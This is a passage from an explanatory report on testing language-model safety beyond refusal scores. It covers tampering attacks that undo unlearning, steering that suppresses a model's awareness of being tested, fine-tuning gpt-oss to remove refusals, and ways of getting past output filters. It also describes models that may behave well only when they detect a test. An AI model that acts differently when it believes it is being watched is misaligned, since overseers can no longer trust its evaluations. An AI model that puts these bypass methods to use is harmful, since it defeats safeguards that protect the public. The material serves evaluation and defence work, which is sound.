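|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
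| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, which redirects a model's activations on hazardous topics, looks almost perfect when testers use only prompts. Tampering restored nearly all of the original model's score on those topics. TAR held up much better against tampering, but its model's output was often not fluent, and it scored 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78.

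A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Those passages are far too little material to teach the models hundreds of answers again, so the models must still have had most of the knowledge. Che and colleagues say that leading unlearning methods can be undone within 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.

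They then compared tampering with prompt attacks across all 65 models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from team members outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

The success of prompt attacks was harder to predict. Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed embeddings or activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the five prompt attacks, but this mostly did not hold for the institute's attack. Tests that removed weights or fine-tuned models on unrelated text remained informative. In one analysis, adding tampering results to a statistical model raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt attack success from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results on one set of biology questions did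 not strongly predict results on another set from the institute.

Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate that known prompt attacks rarely exceed, but it doesn't predict what users will achieve. For the model with representation rerouting, those prompt attacks could get far less than the 66% from a hosted copy, while someone who downloaded the model could get far more than the 28%. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, since they all derive from one model and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs.

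### Steering as a safety test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and adding more test prompts may not solve this problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was in a test. A model that behaves well only because it has detected the test could get an excellent refusal score and then act differently with real users.

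To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers can suppress the activations that represent being in a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Mishra and colleagues write that Anthropic did this with "Claude 4.5", which had given almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, and that the model misbehaved 8% of the time under one steering vector. The figure is uncertain because they cite the system card for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

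Anthropic has continued to use white-box methods to check whether its behavioural tests can be trusted. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, then examined the effect of suppressing them. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

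If a model complies with harmful requests after steering suppresses its awareness of being tested, it would not necessarily comply when it believed a situation was real. The steering vector may instead have weakened its refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering can interfere with refusal as a side effect, and that the effect is larger in bigger models. Removing the part of a vector that acts on refusal reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help rule out general disruption as the cause, and measuring how far the vector overlaps with the refusal direction would help check for weakened refusal.

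The model might also notice the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven chat models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of these changes, including for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. The result doesn't show that models without this training can do the same. Detecting the change also didn't help the trained models resist it, and they were easier to steer than the originals.

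Steering can reveal problems besides harmful compliance. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models along directions for attributes such as gender and measured how their decisions changed. Most models showed substantial bias in credit scoring and judicial decisions, often where changing words in the prompt had suggested little. Auditors can't list every word that hints at gender, so prompt tests may well miss some bias. But steering may produce activations that no real applicant's file would, so the size of the effect doesn't measure how unfairly the model treats actual people.

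### Testing what someone could do with downloaded weights

The case for internal testing is simplest when a developer publishes the weights, because users will have the same access as the testers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise judging open-weight models by how often they refuse, because this measures only the version the developer released. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

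The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Training that rewarded the model for complying cut its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without harming its abilities. The researchers then trained it further on biology questions, which it could use a web browser to answer, and on cybersecurity challenges.

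In one test, the model had to answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored about zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

The fine-tuned model did less well on other tests. It fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. Cybersecurity training made little difference, because the released model had never refused those tasks and its failures came mostly from poor planning and poor use of tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that, even with strong fine-tuning,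 the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either area. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

This approach measures how much the model could help attackers with tasks they don't have the answers to, which matters more for misuse than whether they can force it to emit an exact text.

OpenAI's result is still not a true worst case. Its researchers note that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that someone might do better by adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. The finding that gpt-oss added little risk therefore depends partly on which other models were available in August 2025. OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better way to train them.

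Not all developers are as cautious as OpenAI. Che and colleagues note that the safety tests Meta reported running before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) makes such tests easier to run and compare by collecting tampering attacks and defences in one framework. It measures a model's general abilities as well as its harmfulness, so testers can tell whether an attack left the model capable and compliant or just broke it.

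### Filtering what the model writes

Jiang and Haghtalab distinguish "train-for-safety", which builds restrictions into the weights, from "filter-for-safety", which checks generated text and blocks harmful responses. Training adds no delay and discards no responses, but it can't make an output vector unreachable. A filter can block a forbidden text regardless of how the model produced it.

For an ordinary chatbot, whose users can't set input vectors, the theorem adds little to this argument. The many jailbreaks that work through text alone are better evidence that training isn't enough. Anthropic's two products also show how much a developer may rely on outside safeguards, since the extra ones around Fable 5.1 keep the general public from using the model for certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

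These safeguards seem to work fairly well against people who can only send prompts. After testing the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. For Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. The filters also block some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepts for now as a safety margin.

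A filter can help less than its catch rate suggests. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of harmful answers, multiplying the two rates implies that 0.05% of requests succeed. This holds only if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than average to get past the filter. Attackers will look for requests that get past both, for instance by asking for the answer in a disguised form, so testers need to attack the model and filter together. They should also test each separately, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access doesn't allow separate testing.

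A filter helps only where the attacker doesn't control it. People who download a model can run it without one. An intruder who can change a reply after the filter has checked it can send any text. Many filters are also neural networks, so an intruder who can write to a filter's memory may be able to force its verdict, which takes only one bit of information.

Filters also can't stop every harm that altered vectors cause. A wrong answer planted through a shared cache can look as harmless as the right one, so a filter for dangerous content would let it through. Preventing that requires protecting the cache.

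### One refusal score for three services

Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests that testers type as ordinary prompts. The meaning of this 99% refusal rate depends on how the developer makes the model available.

If the developer hosts the model behind a text box, the score is useful. For requests like those in the test, the true failure rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%, as long as the weights, system prompt and sampling settings stay the same. The developer should also have people search hard for jailbreaks with the filters on, as they would be for users. Steering and fine-tuning can show where to look for weaknesses, but their success rates shouldn't replace the 99% score.

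If anyone can download a model, its score on an output-only safety test describes only the unaltered version. The score still matters to a company building a chatbot on the model and to the chatbot's users. It is almost no help in judging what someone could do by misusing the model, since removing an open model's refusals can cost only a few dollars. To judge that risk, the developer needs to remove the refusals and then measure how much the model can help with dangerous tasks.

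The third service runs the same open-weight model on its own machines but accepts embeddings from customers. Customers can't change the weights or switch off the operator's filters, but they can send vectors like those Schwinn and colleagues used to break nearly every refusal. The 99% is therefore a poor guide to what these customers could get the model to write. The operator should test with optimised vectors sent through the real interface, and count only the harmful answers that get past the output filter. If the operator turns off embedding inputs, customers can send only text and the 99% becomes useful again.
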